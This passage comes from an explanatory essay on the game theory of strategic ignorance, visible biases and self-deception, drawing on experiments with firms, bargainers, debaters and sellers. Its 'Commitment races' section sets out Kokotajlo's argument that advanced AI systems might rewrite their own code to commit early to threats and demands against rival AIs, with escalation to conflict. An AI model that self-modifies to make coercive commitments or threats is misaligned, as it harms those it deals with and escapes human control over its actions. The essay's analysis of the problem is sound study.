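An agency that expects companies to refuse information can change what it publishes, which may leave the companies worse off. Taneva and Wiseman show that in some games the right to refuse information leaves every player worse off, even when the provider wants to maximise the players' payoffs. Some changes that persuade players to look at the information also make it less useful.

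Ignorance can also encourage investment. A supplier may hesitate to invest in cutting its costs if a powerful buyer will learn of the saving and demand a lower price. Taneva and Wiseman (2022), in an earlier version of their paper, cite research showing that such a buyer can encourage the supplier to invest by publicly committing not to learn what the supplier knows.

### Whether people see the advantage

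Poulsen and Roos tested their demand game on 254 people at the University of Copenhagen. Participants played 15 rounds, with a random partner each time, and 100 points were worth about $3.60. In one version, A learned before making a demand whether B had chosen to look. In another, B had the same choice but A didn't learn what B chose, so B had nothing to gain from ignorance. The second version serves as a control, because people who avoid information for other reasons, such as protecting their self-image, should do so there too.

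B players refused to look 70.7 per cent of the time when A could observe the choice, but only 18.2 per cent of the time when A couldn't. In a further version, in which B chose after A had already made a demand, they refused 11.2 per cent of the time. The theory predicts these differences, but people needed practice. When A could observe them, fewer than 40 per cent of B players refused to look in the beginning, and more than 85 per cent refused by the end. Poulsen and Roos note that most people accepted useful information from the start but took longer to learn to avoid harmful information.

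Those players were avoiding news of a rival's move. Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, studied ignorance of the game itself, as in Osborne's example. They showed pairs of participants two games. The players had common interests in both games in one set-up, conflicting interests in both in another, and one game of each type in a third. Each participant chose whether to learn, at no cost, which game the pair would play, and the partner heard about this choice before play began.

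The participants recognised that forgoing the information could make a partner more cooperative, and they chose as rational players would. In Osborne's game, Bottom is such a cooperative move, because it benefits the row player only if the column player then chooses Left. Together, the two studies suggest that people can learn to use ignorance strategically in simple games with clear rules. Outside the laboratory, it is usually harder to prove that one hasn't looked at the information.

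### Commitment races

In the demand game, only B could refuse to look. If both players can commit before learning what the other has done, each has a reason to commit quickly. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that such a race between advanced AI systems could lead to disaster.

Suppose each player can either commit at once to demanding 99 or wait. If only one of them commits, the other finds out and settles for 1. If both wait, they get 50 each, and if both commit, they get nothing. When the other player commits with probability c, committing is worth 99(1 − c) and waiting is worth c + 50(1 − c), so committing is better when c is below 0.98. In two equilibria, one player commits and the other waits and gets 1. In the only equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each commits with probability 0.98 and expects about 2 points.

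Kokotajlo considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether their options result from someone else's bullying. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat. The relevant order is the one in which agents learn about each other, which may differ from chronological order. An agent that thinks hard enough about a rival to predict its commitment has, in effect, already seen it. Even thinking can therefore harm the agent. Adopting an updateless policy early is like making many commitments at once.

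In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each modify themselves to punish bullies and later find out that they define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other system uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Suppose possible agreements give one system x and the other y, where y is at most 100 and 2x + y is at most 200. The Nash solution is x = 50 and y = 100, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about 67 each. If the system that receives x insists on 67 and the other insists on 100, no agreement satisfies both, and they go to war.

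An obvious objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and make wiser commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early makes them choose before they have learned enough to be wise. He answers the objection that such fights are rare among people by arguing that an AI system could bind itself simply by changing its code, and might have less to fear from retaliation. He is not certain that the problem is serious. The argument seems weaker for agents that expect to deal with each other often, since a reputation for bullying would hurt them, though Kokotajlo thinks early commitment can benefit them even then.

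One proposed remedy is more ignorance. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, originally suggested that an agent could resist pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. This keeps an agent from giving in to a demand it has foreseen, but it can't stop two agents from both demanding 99. The author later found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and now claims only that the scheme might keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating.

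A compulsory delay before commitments take effect would give both sides a chance to see that their commitments conflict and withdraw them. But each side would prefer the other to withdraw first, so the delay may start a new race. The delay also works only if everyone adopts it.

Agents could instead make their commitments less drastic. Suppose B accepts any demand d above 50 with a probability slightly below 50/d. A then expects less than 50 points from such a demand, so A doesn't gain by being greedy. If A sincerely believes that 55 is fair and won't take less, the two still reach agreement about nine times in ten. However, this rule deters A only if A learns of it before committing, and an agent racing to commit has a reason not to find out.

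## Biased beliefs that rivals can see

A biased belief can give an agent the advantage of committing first, even if the agent never sees that advantage or looks for a way to commit. Suppose a firm sincerely overestimates demand for its product and so produces more than it would with an accurate estimate. If its rival knows this, the rival may cut its own output to keep the price from collapsing. The firm then gains from its mistake without knowing that it made one.

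### A two-firm example

Two firms sell the same product and have no costs. They choose their outputs, q₁ and q₂, at the same time, and the market price is

price = 12 − q₁ − q₂.

Economists call this a Cournot game. The intercept, 12, is the price at which buyers would stop buying. Firm 1 earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), so its best output is (12 − q₂)/2. Firm 2's best output is likewise (12 − q₁)/2. If both firms have accurate beliefs, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16.

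Now suppose firm 1 believes that the intercept is 15, and firm 2 knows both the true intercept and firm 1's mistake. Firm 1 then produces (15 − q₂)/2. In equilibrium firm 1 makes 6 units and firm 2 makes 3. The price falls to 3, so firm 1 earns 18 and firm 2 earns 9.

If firm 2 doesn't know about the mistake, it makes 4 units as before. Firm 1 then makes 5.5, the price is 2.5 and firm 1 earns 13.75, which is less than the 16 it would earn with an accurate belief. Firm 1 gains from its mistake only through firm 2's reaction, just as the father in Parfit's robbery gains only through the robber's reaction.

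### Why a small bias pays

According to Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, almost every game offers an advantage of this kind. Suppose firm 1 overestimates the intercept by t. If firm 2 doesn't notice, firm 1 makes 4 + t/2 units and earns

(4 + t/2)(4 − t/2) = 16 − t²/4.

If firm 2 does notice, firm 1 makes 4 + 2t/3 units, firm 2 makes 4 − t/3, and firm 1 earns

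(4 + 2t/3)(4 − t/3) = 16 + 4t/3 − 2t²/9.

When t is 0.3, the unnoticed mistake costs firm 1 about 0.02, while the visible one earns it an extra 0.38.

The loss is tiny because an accurate firm is already at the top of its profit curve, which is flat there. A small step away from the top lowers profit in proportion to the square of the step. But a small cut in firm 2's output raises firm 1's profit roughly in proportion to the cut, because firm 2 does not choose its output to maximise firm 1's profit.

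In general, let π be a player's true payoff, x the player's own action and y the rival's action. As the player's bias t increases from zero, the payoff changes at the rate

(∂π/∂x)(dx/dt) + (∂π/∂y)(dy/dt).

The first term, the direct effect, is zero when t is zero, because x is then the player's best action. The second term is the indirect effect, which in the two-firm game is (−4) × (−1/3) = 4/3. Heifetz and colleagues prove that the indirect effect is non-zero for almost every combination of a game and a type of bias. Some amount of bias is therefore better than none if the rival is unbiased. They also prove that if players who earn more become more common over time, the population doesn't converge on players who maximise their true payoffs. Their results cover both false beliefs about payoffs and motives such as altruism and spite.

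The theorem assumes that players choose from a continuous range of actions and that their payoffs change smoothly with what they do. It also assumes that the equilibrium is not at the edge of that range and that no other equilibrium lies arbitrarily close to it. Each player must respond to what the other is really trying to maximise, so the bias has to be visible. In a game with only a few possible actions, a slight bias often has no effect, because a player who clearly prefers one action will still choose it. Larger biases can help in some of these games.

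Not every bias helps in these games. If firm 1 visibly believed that the intercept was 9, it would make 2 units and earn only 10. The gain from a helpful bias may also be negligible. Suppose the firms sell slightly different products, so that each unit firm 2 makes lowers firm 1's price by b instead of 1, and vice versa. The best visible bias raises firm 1's profit by 12.5 per cent when b is 1, by less than half a per cent when b is 0.5, and by less than a thousandth of a per cent when b is 0.1. When b is zero, firm 1 faces an ordinary decision problem and has nothing to gain from a false belief, as Good's theorem would suggest.

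### When both sides are biased

Firm 2 can gain from a visible bias too. If each firm had the bias that was best for it given the other's, both would overestimate the intercept by 2.4. Each would then make 4.8 units and earn 11.52. The table gives firm 1's profit first.

| | Firm 2 accurate | Firm 2 overestimates by 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 accurate** | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| **Firm 1 overestimates by 2.4** | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

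Each firm does better with the bias whatever the other believes, but both do worse when both have it than when neither does. Only their customers benefit, because the price falls from 4 to 2.4. Heifetz and colleagues derive a formula for the bias that selection produces in games like this one, and that bias approaches 2.4 as b approaches 1.

When two firms compete on price, both can gain if both are biased. *Naive Analytics Equilibrium* (Berman and Heller, 2020) gives an example in which each firm's unit sales equal 20 minus its own price plus 0.8 times its rival's price. Each firm hires an analyst to estimate how sensitive customers are to price. Staff tend to offer discounts on quiet days, and a naive analyst overlooks this and concludes that discounts do little for sales. The firm then sets its price too high.

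If both analysts are competent, each firm charges about 17 and earns 277. If only one firm has a naive analyst, it charges 22 and its rival raises its price to 19. The naive firm then earns 287 and the rival 351. If both analysts are naive, the firms charge 25 and earn 375 each. As before, each firm gains from its own bias whatever the other does. A firm that fires analysts when profits are low might therefore end up with a naive one. This time the bias also helps the other firm, because it leads both to raise their prices, and customers pay more.

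### Biased-belief equilibrium

The firms above are wrong about their market, but a player can also be wrong about a rival. Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, give each player a function ψ that turns what the rival really does into what the player believes the rival is doing. If the rival's action is s, the player believes it is ψ(s), and for an accurate player ψ(s) = s. A pair of these functions and a pair of strategies form a biased-belief equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

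1. Each player's strategy is a best reply to what that player believes the other is doing.
2. Each player's bias is a best reply to the other's bias. If either player had a different bias, the two would settle into a new equilibrium in which that player earned no more than before.

There may be several new equilibria, and the main version of the definition requires the second condition to hold for at least one plausible one. It also requires beliefs to move in the right direction, so a player never mistakes a price rise for a price cut.

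In one of their examples, two shops stand at opposite ends of a street. Customers are spread evenly along it, and each buys one item from whichever shop is cheaper, including travel. Travelling the whole street costs 1. The shops have no costs and can charge up to 3. As long as the rival charges less than 3, a shop's best price is half the sum of the rival's price and 1. With accurate beliefs, both charge 1, and each earns 0.5 if the total number of customers is set to 1.

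Now suppose that each shop perceives a price of s as 2s − 1, but can't perceive a price below 0 or above 3. If the rival charges between 0.5 and 2, the shop's best reply to the price it perceives is ((2s − 1) + 1)/2 = s, so it matches the rival's price without intending to. If the rival charges more than 2, the shop charges 2. In equilibrium, both charge 2, each believes that the other is charging 3, and each earns 1.

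Neither shop would gain from a different belief. If a new belief led a shop to charge 1.5, its rival would follow and the shop would earn 0.75. If it charged 2.5, its rival would stay at 2 and the shop would earn 0.625. The shops get the benefit of a price-fixing agreement, although each is responding to a price that the other isn't charging.

In the Cournot game, a firm convinced that its rival will make nothing produces 6 units. If the rival responds by cutting back to 3, the firm earns 18, the same as it did by overestimating the intercept. But the rival can protect itself by firmly believing, whatever the evidence, that the other firm will make 4 units. It then keeps making 4 itself, and a firm that makes 6 earns only 12. The rival's belief is accurate as long as nobody deviates. It works like refusing to look at the other side's demand in the bargaining game.

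Every game has at least one biased-belief equilibrium, but false beliefs about the other player don't always help. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is best whatever a player believes the other will do, so changing that belief doesn't change the outcome. Heller and Winter also prove that biased beliefs can't improve the equilibrium payoff in zero-sum games.

### Mistakes that survive experience

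A firm that believed the intercept was 15 would expect a price of 6 when the two firms made 9 units between them. The actual price would be 3, so the firm would soon have reason to doubt its belief. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2025) shows that some useful mistakes can survive this kind of evidence. The paper studies misspecified models, which are sets of hypotheses that don't include the true one. An agent with such a model learns from data, but it can only settle on the false hypothesis that fits best.

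Suppose firm 1 is certain that each extra unit lowers the price by 0.5, when the true figure is 1, and estimates the intercept from past prices. Firm 1 makes 6 units and firm 2 makes 3, so the price is 3. Firm 1 concludes that the intercept is 7.5, because 7.5 − (0.5 × 9) = 3. Given these beliefs, 6 units looks like its best output, and it earns 18. The price is what firm 1 expects on average, because its errors about the slope and the intercept cancel out at the outputs it observes.

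Firm 1 could also have what He and Libgober call an illusion of control. It might believe that the price depends only on its own output, starting at 6 and falling by 0.5 for each unit it makes. It would again make 6 units and see a price of 3. The belief is false, but it gives the right price as long as firm 2 always makes its best reply.

In their framework, an established model is evolutionarily stable against a newcomer if people with the established model earn at least as much on average as those with the newcomer whenever the newcomer is rare enough. A fixed false belief may fail this test against an accurate model if players face several different games, because a commitment that helps in one may hurt in another. Players with a misspecified model can adapt if they learn from results. In one example, players face two games equally often, and those with an accurate model earn 0.35 on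 average. Players with a fixed false belief can earn at most 0.325 against them. Players who combine the illusion of control with learning from results earn 0.40, because they learn which game they are playing and make the best commitment for it.

Learning can also reverse the effect of a bias. An earlier version of the paper, *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (He and Libgober, 2020), considers firms that each receive private information about demand. Some firms overestimate how closely their rivals' information resembles their own. When paired at random with accurate firms, these biased firms earn more than accurate ones if they also have to learn how strongly output affects price, but less if they already know this. Calling a bias useful is therefore risky without knowing what else the agent believes and how it learns.

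None of these models can outperform an accurate one when payoffs don't depend on what others do. When there is only one game, they also give their holders no advantage if opponents can't tell who holds which model.

### Looking biased but acting on the truth

All of these arguments assume that biased players act on their beliefs. Acemoglu and Yildiz (2001), in *Evolution of Perceptions and Play*, object that selection gives no reason to expect this, because it depends only on what agents do. Suppose everyone wrongly thinks that a deadly option is better than a safe one. Only those who choose the option they think is worse will survive.

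Their main example is a game in which player 1 chooses Top or Bottom and player 2 chooses Left or Right. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

Bottom is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, so player 2 chooses Left and both get 1. If player 1 mistakenly thinks Top is always better, and player 2 can see this, player 2 expects Top and chooses Right. Both then get 2, so the mistake seems to have helped player 1.

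But suppose a few player 1s have the same visible misperception and don't act on it. When player 2 sees the misperception and chooses Right, they choose Bottom and get 3, so they become more common. Eventually player 2 does better by ignoring the misperception and choosing Left, and both players get 1 again.

In the two-firm game, firm 1 could use the same trick by appearing to believe that the intercept is 15, so that firm 2 makes 3 units, and then making 4.5 units itself. It would earn 20.25, more than the 18 it gets by acting on its belief. If selection favours firms like this, firm 2 no longer has a reason to cut its output when firm 1 looks optimistic. Acemoglu and Yildiz conclude that agents may keep systematic misperceptions but will develop other biases that cancel them, and will behave as if they were rational. For example, some people might see a useful risk as fun and others might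 see it as reckless, yet both groups would take it. Biases that show up in interviews and experiments may therefore have little effect on decisions that matter.

They allow one exception, in which both players benefit from missing the same piece of information. Player 1 and player 2 each get 3 if they cooperate. If player 1 betrays player 2, player 1 gets 5 on half of all occasions and nothing on the rest. If the players can tell these occasions apart, they can cooperate only when betrayal would get player 1 nothing, and both get nothing the rest of the time. If neither can tell them apart, betrayal is worth 2.5 on average to player 1, so they can cooperate every time. The misperception survives because a player who perceives two situations as the same has to act the same way in both. This exception is really a case of useful ignorance, since a player who accurately believed that betrayal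 had a one-half chance of yielding 5 could make the same choice.

The objection is strong if rivals judge a player by signs of belief, such as confident talk, and can't see how the player turns beliefs into actions. It is weaker if rivals respond to what the player does. If firm 2 learned that firm 1 was making 4.5 units, it would make 3.75 instead of 3. To keep firm 2 at 3, firm 1 has to go on making 6. Firm 2 is then responding to firm 1's visible tendency to produce a lot, and a false belief is only one possible cause of that tendency.

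An owner with accurate beliefs can get the same result by delegating to someone or something with distorted ones. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who use learning software to compete for them. Each user tells their software what production costs, and the programs then play against each other repeatedly, adjusting to one another's choices. One example is the two-firm game on a smaller scale. If both users report honestly, each earns 1/36. If one user reports a cost of 3/8 per unit instead of the true 1/2, that user's software produces more, the other program produces less, and the dishonest user earns 1/32. If both users choose their reports strategically, each earns only 1/50. These profits are in the same proportions as 16, 18 and 11.52.

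The users know their true costs, and the programs do not need to see each other's settings because they learn from each other's play. A firm with accurate beliefs could also publicly commit to making 6 units and earn 18, the most it can earn against a rival that responds optimally. The false belief substitutes for this commitment, so it is useful mainly to a firm that cannot commit itself in another way. In *Bias-Variance Games*, Feng, Gradwohl and colleagues (2019) find a related effect among competing firms that choose learning algorithms, where a firm can lose by making its own algorithm more accurate.

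### Bias that is hard to see or easy to fake

Rivals may notice a bias only some of the time. Suppose firm 2 notices firm 1's overestimate with probability p and otherwise makes 4 units, and firm 1 knows which has happened. Overestimating the intercept by 3 is then worth

18p + 13.75(1 − p),

which is more than 16 only if p is above about 0.53. A small enough bias still pays at any p above zero, because its direct cost is so low. But if p is 0.5, the best bias falls from 3 to about 1.4, and the gain from 2 to 0.47. If p is 0.1, the best bias is about 0.27 and the gain is less than 0.02.

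Heifetz and colleagues also consider a game in which players see each other's biases through random noise. Some bias still survives selection if the noise has a limit, so that players can tell a biased rival from an unbiased one. *The Dynamic Evolution of Preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2005) extends the analysis to players whose rivals can see their biases only in some encounters, and to players who can give up some payoff to send misleading signals. In its main example, bias survives in both cases. If nobody can see a bias, maximising true payoffs is stable. Overconfidence may still help in contests with unseen rivals, but for a different reason, which is that some errors do more harm than others.

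The ability to fake a bias may also evolve. If a sincere belief in high demand makes rivals compete less aggressively, other firms will profit from pretending to hold it. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, model this with players who differ in sophistication. More sophisticated players can sometimes deceive less sophisticated ones about what they want and what they will do, but sophistication itself lowers a player's payoff. When deception fails, the players see each other's preferences.

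In almost all games, the only outcomes that can last are those that maximise the players' combined payoff. Under some further conditions, such an outcome lasts only if a player would gain less by deviating from it than the effective cost of deception. The effective cost is the cost of becoming more sophisticated divided by the chance of deceiving the least sophisticated players, taken at the level of sophistication where this ratio is smallest. For example, if the extra sophistication costs 0.5 and deceives those players a quarter of the time, the effective cost is 2, so cooperation can last even if a player could gain 1.5 by defecting. If the deception worked every time, the effective cost would fall to 0.5 and cooperation could not last.

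## Deceiving oneself in order to deceive others

A firm that only pretends to be optimistic earns more than one that really is, as long as its rival falls for the pretence. But people may find a pretence hard to keep up, because a liar has to hide what they know and may hesitate, fidget or contradict themselves. In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that natural selection may have favoured people who believe their own lies. If animals gain by deceiving each other, selection should favour those that can spot deception. That should in turn favour some self-deception, because an animal can't give away a fact it doesn't consciously know. Trivers thought it naive to expect evolution to produce ever more accurate pictures of the world.

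Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) give the full statement of the hypothesis in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*. They argue that people who believe their own falsehoods don't show the signs that give away a conscious liar, and have less to think about, since a liar must keep track of both the truth and the story. If the falsehood comes out, they may also be punished less, because it looks like an honest mistake. Von Hippel and Trivers add that people who overrate themselves seem more confident than they have reason to be, which brings social advantages even when they aren't hiding anything in particular.

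Suppose a man is selling a car with a noisy, failing gearbox, and a buyer will pay $1,000 more if she thinks the gearbox is sound. If he has convinced himself that the noise is harmless, he can tell her so without seeming uneasy. His false belief helps him indirectly, through its effect on the buyer, but its direct effect is bad because he will keep driving the car without repairing it if she doesn't buy it.

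This resembles the case of the firm that overestimated demand, but that firm gained because its rival could see that it was mistaken. The seller gains only if the buyer sees that he is sincere and doesn't suspect that he is biased. If she knew that most sellers talk themselves into believing in their cars, she would learn very little from his sincerity.

### How one mind can deceive itself

*Self-Deception*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two paradoxes in the idea of lying to oneself. The static paradox is that the seller must believe both that the gearbox is failing, as the deceiver, and that it isn't, as the person deceived. It seems impossible to hold both beliefs in full awareness. The dynamic paradox is that he would have to intend to deceive himself, and knowing about this intention should make the attempt fail. Parfit's dying man had the same problem,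 which is why the hypnotist had to make him forget the visit.

Von Hippel and Trivers answer that the mind is divided. Conscious memories and attitudes can differ from unconscious ones, and controlled mental processes can differ from automatic ones. The seller might therefore remember the truth about the gearbox unconsciously while he talks to the buyer. If he became aware of it again after she left, he could still have the car repaired, and the false belief would do him very little harm. But this requires him to become aware of the truth at the right time.

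A simpler answer is that self-deception doesn't involve a lie at all. The seller only has to handle his evidence in a biased way. He might test the car on smooth roads, where the gearbox makes least noise. He might blame the noise on cold weather, or forget what a mechanic told him last year. He never has to hold two contradictory beliefs or plan to deceive himself. He does have to overlook his own bias, however, because an agent that updates correctly can't expect to raise its credence in a claim by choosing what to look at. In the notation used for Good's theorem,

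Σₑ p(e) p(h | e) = p(h).

The average credence after looking, weighted by how likely each result is, equals the credence before looking.

For example, suppose a woman has credence 0.5 that she did better than most people on a test. She then receives a report that is right 75 per cent of the time, whether or not she did better. Good news should raise her credence to 0.75 and bad news should lower it to 0.25. She expects each half the time, so her average credence should stay at 0.5. If she discounts bad news and lowers her credence only to 0.40, the average rises to about 0.58. If she instead interprets the news correctly but forgets bad news half the time, returning to 0.5 when she does, the average is about 0.56. If she knew that she forgot only bad news, she could infer that any report she had forgotten was bad.

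Biased search works in a similar way. A man who has answered 30 questions might check the ten answers he feels surest of and find that eight are right. If he concludes that he got about 24 of the 30 right, his mistake is to treat those ten as typical, even though he has not misjudged any single answer.

### Confidence before an interview

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested whether people become more confident when they can gain from persuading others. At a laboratory in Munich, 288 participants had ten minutes to solve 15 visual puzzles from an intelligence test. The experimenters then told half of them, the contestants, that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers" in short interviews that they had done well. The other half, the controls, had not yet heard about the interviews.

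Each participant then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of a random group of four. The payment rule made it best to answer honestly. For each chance on a list, participants chose between a bet that paid €3 if they were in the top two and a lottery that paid €3 with that chance. The computer then picked one chance from the list at random and gave them the option they had chosen for it. Someone who was 60 per cent sure but claimed to be 80 per cent sure might therefore keep the bet when they could have had a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of winning.

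Contestants put their chance at 62.0 per cent on average, compared with 57.8 per cent for controls. This difference is only just significant at the usual 5 per cent level (P = 0.049), and is no longer so if one control participant, who gave an estimate of 5 per cent, is excluded. A follow-up with 400 new participants makes the result more convincing, as it found a larger difference, 60.8 per cent against 54.4 per cent (P = 0.006).

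Since exactly half the participants were in the top two of their group, unbiased estimates would average about 50 per cent. The controls were therefore about 8 points too confident in the first experiment and 4 in the second. The prospect of an interview added about 4 points in the first and 6 in the second. It seems to cause overconfidence, but much of the overconfidence was present without it.

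Schwardmann and van der Weele next tested whether confidence helps in the interview. Confident contestants may also be more charming or have done better on the test, so the experiment randomly varied how confident contestants were. Before the interviews, each contestant saw a ball that the computer had drawn from one of two urns. If the contestant was in the top two, the urn held 15 black balls and 5 red ones. Otherwise it held 5 black and 15 red. A black ball therefore suggested that the contestant was in the top two, but each contestant had a one-in-four chance of seeing the misleading colour. Two people who had done equally well could thus go into their interviews with different levels of confidence by luck.

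In each interview, the contestant said one sentence stating how likely they were to be in the top two. The employer had a few seconds to study the contestant's face and body language, and later estimated the same likelihood. The employers were the former controls and could earn money for accurate estimates.

Among contestants with the same true result, a black ball raised employers' estimates by 5.65 points. The ball raised the contestants' own confidence by roughly 18 points, so each extra point of confidence raised evaluations by about

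5.65 / 17.7 ≈ 0.32 points.

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.57. Most of the effect remained after Schwardmann and van der Weele controlled for the number contestants stated, so employers seem to have responded to the contestants' manner as well.

This shows that private confidence can be persuasive, but a black ball gave contestants good reason to be confident, so they hadn't deceived themselves. If self-deceived confidence works equally well, the 4.2 points of confidence that contestants gained from expecting an interview would raise their evaluations by only about 1.3 points out of 100. Even this gain would lower other contestants' evaluations, because each employer's four estimates had to add up to 200. If all four contestants became equally more persuasive, none would benefit.

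Trivers's hypothesis also implies that sincere confidence should matter more when listeners are better at spotting lies. Schwardmann and van der Weele expected to see this in the third of their sessions where employers took a three-minute course on signs of lying, such as fidgeting and fast breathing. But the estimated effect of an extra point of confidence in these sessions was −0.25, not significantly different from zero, and employers' evaluations followed the contestants' true performance instead. By chance, however, very few contestants in these sessions saw a ball of the wrong colour, which made it hard to separate the effect of confidence from that of ability. The result doesn't support the hypothesis, but it is too unreliable to be strong evidence against it.

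### Choosing flattering evidence

These contestants became more confident before they received any feedback. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes another experiment, by Smith, Trivers and von Hippel, in which people were paid to present a man called Mark as either good or bad. They gathered information about him in a biased way, came to believe their own case, and then convinced others.

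In *Strategically delusional* (2020), Soldà, Ke and colleagues gave 600 people an online general-knowledge test with 30 scored questions. Half then had to write an essay persuading reviewers that they had done well, and afterwards estimated their own scores. The other half estimated their scores first and then wrote the essay. Both the essay and the estimate paid up to a few dollars, and nobody knew about the second task until they had finished the first.

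Both groups got about 24 questions right. Soldà and colleagues reported in their 2019 working paper that those who began with the persuasion task estimated their scores 0.65 of a question higher than the other group did. They also thought they had beaten 73 per cent of the other participants, compared with 70 per cent in the other group. But participants on average slightly underestimated their scores while overestimating their rank, so the higher score estimates may have been partly a move towards the truth. Participants also gave these estimates after writing their essays, so the writing itself might have changed their minds.

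Some participants could choose ten questions and find out whether they had answered them correctly. Those about to write a persuasive essay chose questions they had answered correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those about to estimate their scores. Most of this gap arose because the second group picked questions that were harder for them than average, rather than because the first group searched for good news. The second group may have been checking the answers they were least sure of, which is a sensible way to learn something new.

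A laboratory version with 100 students gives better evidence of bias. Students who expected to persuade chose questions on which they had done about 12 percentage points better than on the whole test, while the others chose questions on which they had done about 5 points worse. But the online study found no clear evidence that being free to choose the feedback widened the difference in beliefs.

The evidence on persuasion was weaker. Online reviewers gave slightly higher estimates to people who had written their essays first, but didn't overestimate these people's scores significantly more. Laboratory reviewers showed no significant difference either. The working paper concluded from further statistical analysis that the extra confidence did make people more persuasive, but the published version calls the evidence only suggestive.

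### Debaters, litigants and advisers

People in these experiments had little experience and not much at stake. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) looked for the same effect at four international debating competitions. Debaters there learn the motion and their randomly assigned side, then have 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the speeches, the researchers asked them about facts that would help one side or the other. Before a debate on free movement in the European Union, for example, they asked whether more than 35 per cent of Britons in a survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. A correct belief improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize.

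Schwardmann and colleagues questioned 473 debaters on 19 motions. They found no difference in factual beliefs between the two sides before the debaters learned which one they would argue for. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters gave about 7 points more credence to facts that suited their own side than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win in other rooms, where their own skill couldn't affect the result. The results for donations to charities connected with the motions were unclear. Neither an hour of hearing the opposing arguments nor raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 removed the bias.

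The effect was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies, but similar in size to the one Schwardmann and van der Weele had found among contestants in Munich. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the laboratory average may be higher because journals favour striking results or because laboratory studies use especially divisive topics.

These results support Trivers's hypothesis less clearly than they might seem to. Everyone at a debating competition knows that sides are assigned at random, so debaters have no lie to hide and judges have no reason to look for one. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side did score higher, but this could be because they knew more arguments for that side, rather than because sincerity made them more persuasive.

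Schwardmann and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for part of the bias. While preparing, debaters look mainly for arguments for their own side, so they find more of them, and they then treat what they find as typical of the arguments overall. Self-deception may therefore be a by-product of preparing to persuade, even if it doesn't make anyone more persuasive.

Self-deception can also be harmful. In a 1995 experiment by Babcock and colleagues, pairs of people argued opposite sides of a fictitious court case. Some pairs learned their roles before reading the evidence, and the rest learned them afterwards. The two sides' views of a fair settlement were about $26,000 further apart in the pairs that learned their roles first. Everyone had read the same documents, so the difference came from biased interpretation rather than a biased search for evidence. Such beliefs can help a litigant argue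 sincerely, but they also make it harder to compromise. In a later replication, the effects were about half as large.

Financial advisers have a reason to deceive themselves, since they may earn a commission on a product that doesn't suit the client. Gneezy and colleagues (2020) found that advisers who learned about the commission before assessing the product were more likely to say they believed clients would prefer it than those who learned about it afterwards. But these advisers earned nothing for stating their beliefs accurately, so they may only have been defending their advice.

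Van Zant (2021) found that advisers' overconfidence reflected self-promotion rather than self-deception. An adviser can sound certain to a client and still know how uncertain he is, so confident talk is poor evidence of self-deception. The Munich and debating experiments provide stronger evidence because they measured private beliefs and paid people to be accurate.

### Whether people can spot lies

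Trivers's argument depends on liars risking detection. If listeners can't tell when someone is lying, a conscious liar gets the same benefit as someone who believes the falsehood, and keeps an accurate belief. Vrij (2011), in *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive*, objects that von Hippel and Trivers offer no evidence for their claim that people are quite good at detecting lies, and that existing research contradicts it. According to ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016), reviews of hundreds of studies put people's average accuracy at 54 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent that guessing would give if half the statements were lies.

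We can work out what this leaves for the man with the failing gearbox. Suppose that buyers are right 54 per cent of the time about both liars and honest sellers. They then disbelieve a liar 54 per cent of the time and a sincere seller 46 per cent of the time. Believing his own story raises his chance of getting the extra $1,000 by 8 percentage points, which is worth

(0.54 − 0.46) × $1,000 = $80.

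Self-deception is better than lying only if the false belief costs the seller less than $80. If buyers were right 70 per cent of the time, that limit would rise to $400.

Von Hippel and Trivers reply that laboratory studies understate how well people detect lies. The liars in these studies usually have little to lose, and their listeners are often strangers who can't question them. A man who lies to his wife about money faces someone who knows him well and can keep asking questions. Vrij finds such replies unconvincing. The replies are plausible but need evidence that detection is much better under those conditions. Even a small advantage could matter to natural selection if people often had chances to deceive each other and the false beliefs did little harm. Such an advantage is much less likely to justify a false belief about something as expensive as a gearbox.

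The other supposed advantages don't depend on listeners noticing nervous behaviour. A seller who believes his own story has less to keep track of, and if the gearbox fails a week later, the buyer may forgive an honest mistake. Vrij also objects that people who believe their own stories aren't lying. That is true, but the buyer has still paid too much, and the seller's sincerity might protect him from her anger. That protection would weaken if people began to blame sellers for failing to check.

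A group can often get the same advantages without anyone deceiving themselves. A car dealer who knows about a fault could leave the sales staff uninformed. The staff would sincerely tell customers that they knew of no problem, while the dealer still knew about it and could decide which cars to repair. This divides knowledge between people the way von Hippel and Trivers think a single mind divides it. The buyer is no better off, but the dealer avoids most of the harm a false belief would cause.

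### Self-deception without an audience

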